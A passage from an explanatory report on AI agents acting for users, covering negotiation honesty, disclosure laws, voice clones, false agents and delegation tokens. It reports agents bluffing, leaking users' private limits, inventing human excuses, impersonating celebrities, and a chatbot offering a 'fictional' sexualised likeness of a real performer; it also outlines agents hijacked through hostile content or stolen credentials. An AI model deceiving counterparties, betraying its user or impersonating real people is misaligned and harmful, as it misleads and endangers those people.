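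The bluffing was not profitable. The side that knew less took 58% to 70% of the available gain because it opened with tougher offers, while the better-informed side conceded more. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding only profit, it got better prices and became less honest, although deception was not part of the reward. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. A company that rewarded its agents for saving users money could also make them less honest without intending to.

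People bluff too. Ruth might tell Tom she can't go below £40 when she would take £30. The study didn't compare agents with human hagglers, so it doesn't show that agents bluff more than the people they would represent.

Other agents instead tell the other side too much. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in simulated disputes and sales, from refunds to rent deposits. Depending on the model, agents revealed their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one case, a provider had offered a $140 credit on an internet bill. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed "at or above $145", and it got $145.

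In 48% of the agreements, the agent breached a duty to its user, such as by revealing private information or accepting terms without a required approval. Liu programmed the other side to exploit every disclosed limit, which real opponents often fail to do, and did not test the most capable commercial models. The results also exclude false statements to the other side, so they measure the agents' loyalty but not their honesty.

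In one small study with real people and real goods, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude traded belongings for 69 employees without consulting them during the negotiations. The agents made 186 deals, and participants were broadly satisfied. One agent looking for a bicycle announced that it had up to $100 to spend, though it still got the bike for $65. Another, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had replied late because it was busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that the model was playing a human online. The agent had given a colleague false information about a real person's life, though the excuse seems harmless. The study did not measure how common such inventions were.

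### What an agent owes the other side

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent such as Pine AI, which handles phone disputes over bills and subscriptions, faces a conflict that an ordinary chatbot doesn't, because it talks to someone other than the user it works for. Helping that person can be disloyal to the user.

Developers' published rules differ in how clearly they forbid an agent from deceiving people other than its user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, says that the model should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including people on the other side of a negotiation. It rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements. OpenAI's Model Spec, at least in its 2025 versions, words its main honesty rule as a duty not to mislead the user, which makes it less clear whether the agent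 may mislead the recipient. Much of the bluffing in the grocery experiment would violate Anthropic's standard, as would the misdirection by Claude Opus 5 in the simulated workplace.

An agent can be honest and loyal without telling the other side everything. Under the instructions in *Loyal Agents* (2026), an agent should be truthful but should not reveal, confirm or imply private information that the other side could use against the user. This works in most haggling. If Tom asks for Ruth's lowest price, her agent can offer the desk for £45 without claiming that this is the lowest she would take.

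The conflict is harder to avoid when refusing to answer reveals something. If Tom asks whether anyone else wants the desk, and nobody does, "I'd rather not say" may tell him enough to offer less. Ruth might have lied, so an agent that follows Anthropic's rule could cost her money. Some users may prefer an agent that is willing to lie. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past die reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A developer that requires its agents to be strictly honest with recipients may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

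## Must recipients be told that an agent is speaking, and what happens when they are?

Even a strictly honest agent can puzzle its recipient. Ruth leads a design team. While she is away, her colleague Omar asks her agent whether a new booking page can go live before its accessibility test. The agent identifies itself as an agent and says Ruth is happy to launch first and test afterwards. Omar is surprised, because Ruth has always insisted on testing first.

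Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, distinguish three possible explanations for a doubtful message of this kind.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | What Omar should do |
|---|---|---|
| Schema gap: the agent's picture of the person is incomplete or wrong | Ruth only ever stated her rule in conversation, so the agent has no note of it | Keep to the rule and get Ruth to correct the notes |
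| Epistemic gap: the recipient doesn't know the person's real view | Ruth changed her mind last week and told her agent but not Omar | Launch the page |
| Model artifact: the language model made an error | The agent has a note of the rule, but the model told Omar what he seemed to want to hear | Ignore the answer |

Omar sees the same sentence in every case. He could ask the agent why Ruth changed her mind, but agents can make up reasons, as Muse apparently did when it explained how it had seen a columnist's messages.

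People usually learn a tool's limits by seeing it fail, as when a satnav sends a driver down a dead end and she becomes wary of it in that part of town. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that the limits of an agent like Ruth's are "structurally unlearnable" for her colleagues, because only Ruth knows the right answers. That goes too far, since Omar can ask Ruth when she returns, and after a few such checks he would have some idea of which subjects her agent gets wrong. The researchers themselves recommend easy ways to pass doubts back to the real person. But checking takes effort, and it can be awkward, because telling Ruth that her agent sounds wrong may come across as a criticism of her.

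Their paper is an argument from design work, not an experiment. They noticed the problem while planning a simulated office with agents that represent real employees. They have not yet measured how often colleagues pick the wrong explanation.

Omar at least knew that he was dealing with an agent. If he had thought Ruth wrote the message, he would probably have launched the page, assuming that she had changed her mind. Disclosure gives a recipient a reason to consider the other two explanations, but it doesn't help him choose between them. To help with that choice, Andersson and Elmqvist suggest marking which views the person stated and which the agent inferred.

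### How people treat someone's stand-in

*Dittos* (Leong, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the earliest substantial study of stand-ins at meetings, tested agents that look and sound like an absent colleague and know something about them. After focus groups with 24 people, the researchers ran meetings with ten groups, 39 people in all, from a large technology company. The groups met both a Ditto and a "Delegate", an agent that did not resemble the absent person. The Dittos in particular showed promise in creating a feeling of presence and trust, and in informing decisions.

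The meetings used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a human operator secretly does some of the work that participants attribute to the machine, so they tested how people respond to a stand-in, not how well software can act as one. The result is also less reassuring from Omar's side, because if a familiar person's face and voice increase trust, they do so whether or not the agent knows what that person thinks. *IRL Dittos* (2025), which describes similar agents for physical offices, lists people's reluctance to challenge an AI's decisions among the known problems with AI proxies.

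Recipients may have to obey an agent that speaks for their manager. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Participants wrote short stories about a future in which managers send AI clones of themselves to do part of their job, then reacted to each other's stories in role. This method is good at bringing out hopes and fears, but it can't show how people would behave with a real clone.

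Participants expected some of their trust in a manager to carry over to the clone. One manager thought a clone would be a better messenger than an assistant, because an assistant is "another person who might distort information". The experiments on AI drafting give little support for this idea, since models changed how people's views came across even when working from those people's own words.

Workers accepted clones of their managers for quick answers and routine information but resented the idea of a clone replacing a personal conversation. They would take it as a sign that their work was unimportant, and one asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. Some also imagined being unable to tell whether a message came from the manager or the agent. One manager worried that he would come back to find people blaming him for things his agent had said.

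Evidence from a real platform looks more positive. *When Influencers Delegate Replies* examines a major social media platform that let influencers use an AI agent to answer comments. The platform introduced the feature gradually, so the researchers could compare changes in behaviour between users who had received an AI reply and users who had not. Those who received one commented more on the influencer's later posts, particularly when the reply was quick, relevant and in the influencer's style. The effect was stronger among loyal followers and when the influencer had rarely replied before, and weaker for commercialised influencers.

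The followers and the workers may have responded so differently because a follower whose comments usually went unanswered gains something from an automatic reply, while an employee may lose a conversation she used to have. The increase in comments doesn't show that followers trusted the replies, or that they would have liked them as much from an agent with a less convincing style.

### Can recipients tell for themselves?

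Disclosure matters partly because most people can't reliably recognise AI writing. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman report six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a human or an AI had written someone's self-presentation, such as a dating profile. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

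News readers did no better in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026). When they rated whether a human or a machine had written each text, their ratings of human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Text from small open models fooled them as well as text from GPT-4o did. Their accuracy improved with practice over the first 15 to 20 texts but fell after about 30, as tired readers increasingly called everything fake.

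*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) describes a study by Richter and Larsson in which evaluators correctly identified 67% of human-written texts but only 32% of AI-written ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would be about 50%, so the evaluators mostly answered "human" whether or not a human had written the text. A recipient who did the same would fail to recognize most messages from an agent.

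People can sometimes tell when text was produced with AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters were good at spotting survey answers that participants had produced with AI, apparently because these were more polished and detailed. The researchers think the raters succeeded mostly because the participants hadn't tried to hide their use of AI. Avatar agents are harder to spot because their developers often want them to copy the user's style.

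*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) comes closest to testing that situation. Middle-school pupils played a live chat game against AI players that imitated the writing of particular participants, and they got better at detecting the AI players with repeated exposure. But the pupils were playing a game about impostors, whereas Tom has no particular reason to suspect a message from his neighbour's account. Many messages, such as "Yep, I'm here!", are also too short to analyse.

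### What a label costs the sender

Many users have a good reason not to disclose that they are using an agent. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute this to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that using AI seemed less appropriate. The loss of trust occurred whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved.

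*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which a label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but did make its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) adds that recipients take disclosed AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity, and that users of AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to. Ruth could probably let a labelled agent arrange the collection of her desk without much harm, but a labelled message of condolence would be more likely to make her seem insincere.

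The size of the penalty also depends on the reader. People who like AI react less strongly to disclosure, and *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) notes that people who know more about AI tend to see its use as pragmatic, while others may see it as incompetence or laziness. The wording can also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure reduced trust.

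Most of this research concerns news, advertising and other texts for an audience. None of the experiments described here tested a label on a private message from someone the reader knows. A neighbour who learns that an agent wrote a message may be more forgiving than a customer would be, or may take it more personally.

If the results do carry over, users have an incentive not to label their agents' messages. A user who labels them loses some trust at once, but one who doesn't loses it only if the recipient finds out, and most of the benefit of labelling goes to the recipient. Concealment can also harm people who write everything themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that the loss of trust appears in settings where readers believe that some of the content is AI-generated and some is not. Once Tom knows that several neighbours use agents, he may become suspicious of a message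 that Ruth typed herself.

### Who has to disclose in the European Union

The European Union deals with this incentive by putting the main duty on the company behind the agent. Article 50(1) of its AI Act applies to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. If the system interacts directly with people, the provider must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI.

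The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed other parts of the AI Act in July, did not delay it. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) explains that the only extension under Article 50 was for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with that duty, so the extension has now ended.

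The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent that can contact people in the course of its tasks, for example by managing correspondence or negotiating, must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't know whether the agent will contact people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself mentions only the fact that the recipient is dealing with an AI system. A provider could therefore argue that naming the user goes beyond what the law requires, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

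Suppose that Ruth and Tom lived in Dublin and her agent wrote to him unasked about the parking plan. The agent's provider would have to ensure that Tom learned by the first message that he was dealing with an AI. Ruth would have no such duty, because Article 50(1) does not apply to her. The Act also exempts people from the duties of a deployer (a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority) when their use is purely personal and non-professional, but this exemption does not cover the provider. Selling one old desk would presumably count as personal use, but regularly making money from selling furniture would be professional.

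The result changes if Ruth approves the message. Article 50(1) does not require disclosure when a person properly reviews an AI's text and sends it as the main party to the conversation. The law therefore roughly separates messages sent after approval from those the agent sends unasked. The European Commission warns that it is not enough for a person merely to have the chance to review the text. It is still open to argument whether a user who approves forty emails a day at a glance has "properly reviewed" them.

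Disclosure also has to be easy to notice. An AI label at the top of an email is acceptable, but a sentence in the terms of service, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. Signing a message "Ruth's assistant" would therefore not meet the requirement. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Providers can skip the notice only when there is almost no doubt that the recipient knows they are dealing with an AI.

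An agent that follows these guidelines can still use Ruth's favourite phrases, but it can't pass for Ruth when it writes unasked. Once its messages name both the agent and the user, it is no longer an avatar agent in the fullest sense, and the arrangement is close to ordinary delegation.

Article 50(4) also requires deployers to label deep fakes, which can include cloned voices and faces. The European Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deep fake, so the company would have to label the video even if the executive had approved it. A private person who sent friends a video of her own avatar would not have to label it, but the provider would still have to mark the file in machine-readable form.

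Open-source software is not exempt from Article 50. But the provider may be harder to identify when someone assembles an agent at home, because the article does not apply to suppliers of components that are not AI systems themselves.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority. Tom could therefore report an unlabelled agent, but only if he realised he had been talking to one.

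### What the American state laws cover

American states mostly regulate businesses that use chatbots, and their rules for individuals are narrow. The best known, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies to "any person", including a private user. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the message's content in order to bring about a commercial sale or influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

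Ruth might come close to breaking this law if she told her agent to pose as her and invent a rival buyer for the desk. A truthful message would not break it, and neither would an honest mistake about her opinion. Even inventing the buyer might not break it, because the preceding section of the code defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Ruth uses her own account every day, and an agent that writes some of her messages probably doesn't make it a bot.

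California considered a broader rule, Assembly Bill 410, which would have required disclosure from any person who used a bot to communicate autonomously with someone else, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025. The California Legislature did pass *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) in September, but that bill concerns customer service chatbots.

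Other states set different limits. According to DLA Piper (2026), New Jersey's law covers only sales and advertising. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* presents Maine's law, in effect since September 2025, as the basic model for consumer transactions. A newer group of laws covers companion chatbots, which maintain something like a relationship with their users. In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June, and Hawaii's was awaiting signature.

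| Rule | Who has to disclose | Does it apply when a private user's agent messages a stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The provider | Yes, unless the user properly reviews and sends the message |
| EU, Article 50(4), on deep fakes | The deployer | No, if the use is purely personal |
| California, section 17941 | Anyone who uses a bot | Only for deception meant to bring about a sale or influence a vote, and perhaps not from an account that the user also uses |
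| New Jersey | Anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate | Possibly in a private sale, otherwise no |
| Maine | Someone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | Probably not |
| Utah | A "supplier" using generative AI in a consumer transaction | No, unless the user is acting as a supplier |
| Companion chatbot laws | The provider | Generally no, because they protect the chatbot's own users |

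The table's entry for companion laws is the least certain. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* notes that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broad language that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". A recipient could try to argue that these laws therefore protect him. But the duty is to inform "users", and Ruth, the user in the ordinary sense, already knows that her agent is an AI.

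These laws also face federal opposition. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. For now, Americans who receive a message from someone's personal agent have to rely mainly on the product or the user to tell them that an agent is speaking.

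### Labels and manners in practice

Some products tell recipients that an agent is speaking. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes a digital twin that answers colleagues' questions in Teams and Outlook on behalf of the company's employees. Each message starts with a label identifying it as the agent's, and the message quotes the original question. In one hour-long session, DigitalMe handled 158 questions. Microsoft says about 90% of answers in its early experiments were satisfactory. At that rate, around 16 answers in that session would have been unsatisfactory.

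DigitalMe labels its messages, which seems to put it ahead of common practice. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents based on public information and correspondence with developers, found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. The survey came out before Article 50 applied and before Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents, so the share of agents that disclose this may have changed since.

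Messaging platforms could help by displaying a label that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. The European Commission does not hold platforms responsible under Article 50 when they only pass on other people's content, but it strongly encourages them to preserve labels. On Facebook Marketplace, Meta provides both the agent and the messaging system, so it could tell a buyer when Muse has written a reply. Labelling messages sent between different companies' products would require machine-readable proof of whom the agent represents.

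Judges can be less tolerant of an undisclosed AI speaker than customers are. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to show a video to a New York appeal court. According to the Associated Press, the video opened with a younger man addressing the judges, and one of them, Sallie Manzanet-Daniels, asked whether this was Dewald's lawyer. When he replied that he had generated the man with AI, she had the video turned off and told him she did not appreciate being misled. He then presented his case himself. Dewald later apologised and said he had hoped the avatar would speak more fluently than he could.

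The arguments were Dewald's own, and he was entitled to make them. The problem was that an invented speaker delivered them, which the judges had not expected when they agreed to watch a video. If he had mentioned the avatar in his application, they could have refused it beforehand.

Participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops wanted a similar chance to refuse, and proposed a protected right to ask for a human because employees may not feel able to turn down their manager's clone. They disagreed on where this right should apply. A company vice president thought a clone could run all introductory sessions for new staff, but a worker early in her career said that was when she would most want to meet a real person. Another worker suggested that he and his manager should decide together which conversations an agent could handle.

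The same approach could work between neighbours. Ruth could tell Tom once, in her own words, that an agent is handling messages about the desk, and ask him to call her about anything else. He could then trust what the agent says about the desk's width and wait to hear about the parking plan from her.

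## How can others pass as a person or take over their agent?

Ruth can agree with Tom which messages her agent will handle, but a stranger won't keep to that agreement. Suppose a stranger wants Tom to pay a deposit for the desk into the wrong bank account. There are three ways to do it:

| Route | What the stranger needs | What Tom sees or hears |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Recordings, pictures or writing to copy | A call or message that seems to come from Ruth |
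| False agent | Ruth's name and the fact that she is selling a desk | A message from an unfamiliar address, claiming to come from Ruth's agent |
| Compromised agent | Influence or control over Ruth's real agent | A message from Ruth's own account, in her usual style |

### Replicas made without consent

The material for a replica is often public, especially if the person is famous. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used celebrities' names and faces. Users had built many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Her chatbots, including some that did not copy real people, had more than 10 million interactions with users.

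The bots often insisted they were the real stars, and they invited a tester to meet them. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parodies. Some bots had no label, and even on a labelled one, a user might read a message claiming to be from the real singer. People can act on such messages, and Reuters had earlier reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems fell and died on his way to meet a different Meta chatbot, which had invited him to New York.

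Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity bots shortly before the report came out and declined to comment on the removals, but the problem continued. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) describes how, in autumn 2026, the adult performer Vanniall posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse had just told her that the real Vanniall struggled to get AI deepfakes of herself taken down, but it agreed to stay in character. It refused to make the character say yes to everything, explaining that Vanniall's professional work did not amount to personal consent. Then it offered an otherwise identical "fictional" version of her, which accepted and escalated every sexual advance.

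A real fan who used Muse like this could get a false idea of how Vanniall would treat him. Disclosure would not help, because he would already know that he was not talking to her. Fans had told her that they used chatbots to practise talking to her, and a fan had recently grabbed her at a convention and let go only when she mentioned security.

Replicas also appear in products that look much more respectable. In August 2025 the writing software Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave subscribers feedback under the names of authors, journalists and academics who had not agreed to take part. One of them, the journalist Julia Angwin, sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), users saw the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of her career.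 They also saw short comments in her name beside particular passages, and clicking on one showed that the suggestion was "inspired" by her.

One of these comments was "Sharpen the opening". Almost any editor might say that, so a user had no reason to suspect that Angwin hadn't said it. Her name made ordinary advice look like the judgement of a reporter with 25 years of experience. According to the complaint, she might disagree with the advice, and a student who got a bad grade after following it could blame her.

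Superhuman switched the feature off on the day Angwin sued. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the company had announced this before she filed, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026). He apologised and accepted that the experts' concern about the tool misrepresenting their voices was valid, but called the legal claims "without merit". The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl of the federal court in New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). Angwin wrote in her newsletter, *Updates from Julia*, that there was no public list of the experts and that her side hoped to get one through the lawsuit. Some of the experts may still not know that Grammarly gave advice in their names.

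People who are not famous can be copied almost as easily, and sometimes a company's default settings supply the material. In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any public Instagram account and make pictures from its contents unless the account holder had opted out. A day later, the talent agency CAA asked for stronger protection (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Meta withdrew the feature the same week (Hays, 2026, *Meta pulls new AI image feature after days of backlash*).

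People can also be misrepresented on platforms they don't use. In October an Instagram account with about a million followers posted a manipulated picture of the actress Mia Goth in a T-shirt that mocked her former partner, according to AsiaOne's *Mia Goth criticises Meta after AI-manipulated image* (2026). Goth complained to Instagram. She does not use the platform, as Bryant (2026) noted in *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her*, so she had no account from which to tell the same audience that the picture was false.

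### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

A familiar voice is persuasive because people are used to treating it as proof of who is calling. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) mentions an energy firm that lost €220,000 in 2019 to criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice. Cloning has since become cheap. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote, and the man who made the recording was paid $150.

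In the largest recent test, Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, had 1,290 listeners compare recordings of 100 American public figures. Each time, a listener heard a real recording of someone, then a second clip, and said whether both came from the same person. The second clip could be another real recording of that person, a recording of someone else, or a clone made with a commercial system. (Most of the study's 124,876 judgements concerned artificial blends of two voices, but about 4,000 compared a real speaker with their own clone.)

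In an earlier study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people who were not celebrities, using two recordings of each person. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without mentioning that some might be artificial.

| What listeners compared | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) |
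|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% | 83% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% | 11% |

The 59% may overstate how well people reject clones, because they also rejected the real person 31% of the time. A clone was only 10 points less convincing than a genuine recording. Listeners accepted fewer real voices in the newer study than in the older one, probably because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, where a speaker's mood and microphone can differ.

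People also do badly when they know that a voice may be artificial. Barrington and colleagues played another 300 listeners two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then asked them to label single clips as one or the other. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. More practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it.

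These results apply mainly to strangers' voices. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the first speaker, and people match voices more accurately when they know them. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants who knew the speaker often recognised the cloned voice but also mentioned differences from the original. Ruth's sister might therefore notice something odd about a clone that would fool Tom. But those participants were evaluating an animated character at their leisure, and a sister who hears that Ruth has had an accident may not stop to think about her intonation.

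### False agents

A false agent claims that a real person sent it, which is a stronger claim than Expert Review's claim to apply Angwin's ideas. The agent doesn't need to resemble that person. The stranger can copy Ruth's name and the details of the desk from her listing and write to Tom as "Ruth's AI agent".

Fraudsters have long claimed to call on behalf of banks and tax offices. Personal agents give them a new excuse for contacting people from an unfamiliar address, since a real agent may have its own. Posing as an agent also makes a fraudster's mistakes less suspicious. If someone posing as Ruth doesn't know about last week's conversation or writes too formally, Tom may wonder who it is. If they pose as Ruth's agent instead, he may just think her software isn't very good.

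Disclosure can even help an impostor appear honest. A false agent can copy the notice that the European Commission expects from real ones and identify itself as an AI acting for Ruth. Tom would correctly believe that he is dealing with an AI but could be misled about whom it represents. Without technical proof that the agent represents Ruth, he has only the sender's word for it.

The recipient may also be software. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, describe a future in which a traveller's agent arranges a trip by dealing directly with the agents of hotels and train companies. They list agent spoofing, in which one agent poses as another, as a security risk. If Tom had an agent with access to his money, a false agent might get it to pay the deposit before Tom had read any of the exchange.

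### Genuine agents under an outsider's influence

An outsider who can use Ruth's real agent doesn't need to imitate it. They can make it act against her by putting hostile content in something it reads or by using a stolen credential. Kong and colleagues tested attacks on two widely used standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, and concluded that attackers could do severe damage with little effort.

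Tom would then get a message from Ruth's usual address, in their existing conversation about the desk. It might mention the right price and the collection on Saturday, sign off the way she does, and ask for a deposit. Everything he could compare with earlier messages would be correct, and the only false detail would be a bank account number he had never seen before.

A thief with Ruth's email password could send the same message, and could read her old emails to learn who Tom is and how she writes to him. But he would have to do that work for each person he wanted to deceive. Ruth's agent already has notes about her contacts and plans, and it can write to dozens of people in an afternoon and answer their questions. It may also have access to her calendar, messages and payment accounts, whereas a single password usually opens just one of these.

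Ruth may also take longer to notice. Finding an email in her sent folder that she hadn't written would normally make her suspect a break-in, but she is used to seeing unfamiliar messages there because her agent sends them unasked. If Tom replies to ask whether the request is really from her, the compromised agent may answer him. Calling her on a number he already has would be safer, unless the agent also answers her calls.

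How much harm an outsider can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only read a calendar is less useful to a thief than the password to a mailbox. The most dangerous agents have the broad, standing permissions that make them convenient, such as the "always allow" setting that Matt Robb gave Muse.

An outsider may also influence an agent without fully controlling it. The agent could do nearly all of its work properly but quote one buyer a lower price than Ruth had allowed. Muse apparently did something like this to Robb by mistake, with no sign of interference. Neither Ruth nor the buyer could tell from a single message whether the agent had made a mistake or an outsider had interfered. Outside interference is therefore a fourth possible explanation for the kind of answer that surprised Omar.

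### Blaming the agent for a genuine message

People can also blame their agents for messages they wrote themselves, because agents can make mistakes and outsiders can take them over. Suppose Ruth herself writes to Tom that he can have the desk for £40. The next day someone offers her £60, and she tells Tom that her agent sent the message without asking her. Tom can't tell from the message who wrote it, because Ruth and her agent use the same account and the agent copies her style. He can't dismiss her story as far-fetched either, because Robb said much the same about his keyboard and was telling the truth.

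Voice messages would not settle the matter. Barrington and colleagues' listeners took about a third of real voices for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short scam calls, half with human voices and half with generic AI voices. Most listeners thought that five of the eight human recordings were artificial. The study is very small, and people may be more suspicious of a scam call than of a neighbour. Still, if Ruth claimed that a genuine recording of her was a clone, many people who heard it might believe her.

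*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends that anyone interpreting voice evidence consider synthetic speech wherever it is a plausible explanation. The paper describes a school principal in Maryland whose employer put him on leave after an AI-generated recording appeared to show him making racist and antisemitic remarks. He and his family received threats, and police had to protect his home. He deserved to have people consider that the recording might be fake. But a principal who had really made such remarks could ask for the same consideration, so listeners would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

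For a message, the best evidence may be a record of whether Ruth or her agent wrote it, but only Ruth or the company behind her agent has that record, so Tom can't check it himself. If Ruth approved the £40 message at a glance among forty others, she could sincerely deny that she ever agreed to it.

But to use the excuse, Ruth has to admit that she lets software make offers in her name, and Tom may decide to ignore any offer from her account until she confirms it by phone. If her other neighbours do the same, her agent will save her much less time, even when it gets everything right.

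## How can an agent prove whom it represents and what it may do?

If Ruth's agent had a credential showing whom it represents, which agent it is and what it may do, software could check it in a moment and Tom would not need to phone her about every offer. Most of the techniques for this are old and well tested, but they work much better for making purchases than for expressing opinions.

### A token that hides the agent

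When Ruth connects two of her online accounts, she usually relies on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use another on her behalf without learning her password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar that reads a traveller's bookings from an airline. The airline issues an access token, which the calendar presents whenever it asks for the bookings.

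An agent can receive the same kind of token. If the token identifies only Ruth, a marketplace will treat every request as hers and record that she read the enquiries, sent the replies and accepted £40. Nobody can later tell from those records which actions were hers and which were the agent's. The same happens when an agent signs in with her password.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, call this arrangement "impersonation". (They use the word in a technical sense, since Ruth has agreed to the arrangement.) Their document is a standard for exchanging one token for another, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. It also covers delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent. A delegated token for Ruth's agent might contain the following, with invented names:

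```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://market.example.com",
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-agent@example.com" },
  "scope": "listing.read enquiries.reply",
  "exp": 1796493600
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the marketplace that should accept it. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose rights are in use, and the actor, `act`, is the agent using them. Without the `act` line, the token would identify Ruth to the marketplace but not her agent. The `scope` line lists what the agent may do, in this case read the listing and reply to enquiries. The expiry time, `exp`, is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and this token expires at 6 p.m. UTC on 5 December 2026.

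To get this token, the agent sends the issuing server two other tokens, one identifying Ruth and one identifying itself. Ruth's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names the agent allowed to act for her, and the server can refuse any other agent. But under the standard by Jones and colleagues, whoever runs the server decides whether to issue tokens that name both parties. A service can therefore follow the standard fully and still leave agents out of its records.

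Each service decides what its own scope names mean, so "enquiries.reply" might or might not allow an agent to accept an offer. A delegated token would not have cleared up Matt Robb's misunderstanding with Muse, because he thought permission to reply covered less than it did.

### Authenticated delegation

A marketplace where Ruth has an account can look it up, but a courier that has never dealt with her or her agent needs more evidence. South and colleagues propose that any recipient should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Their design uses three credentials to do this.

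Ruth first signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, using OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's extension of OAuth. Many "sign in with" buttons on websites use it. As in an ordinary login, the provider gives her an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is.

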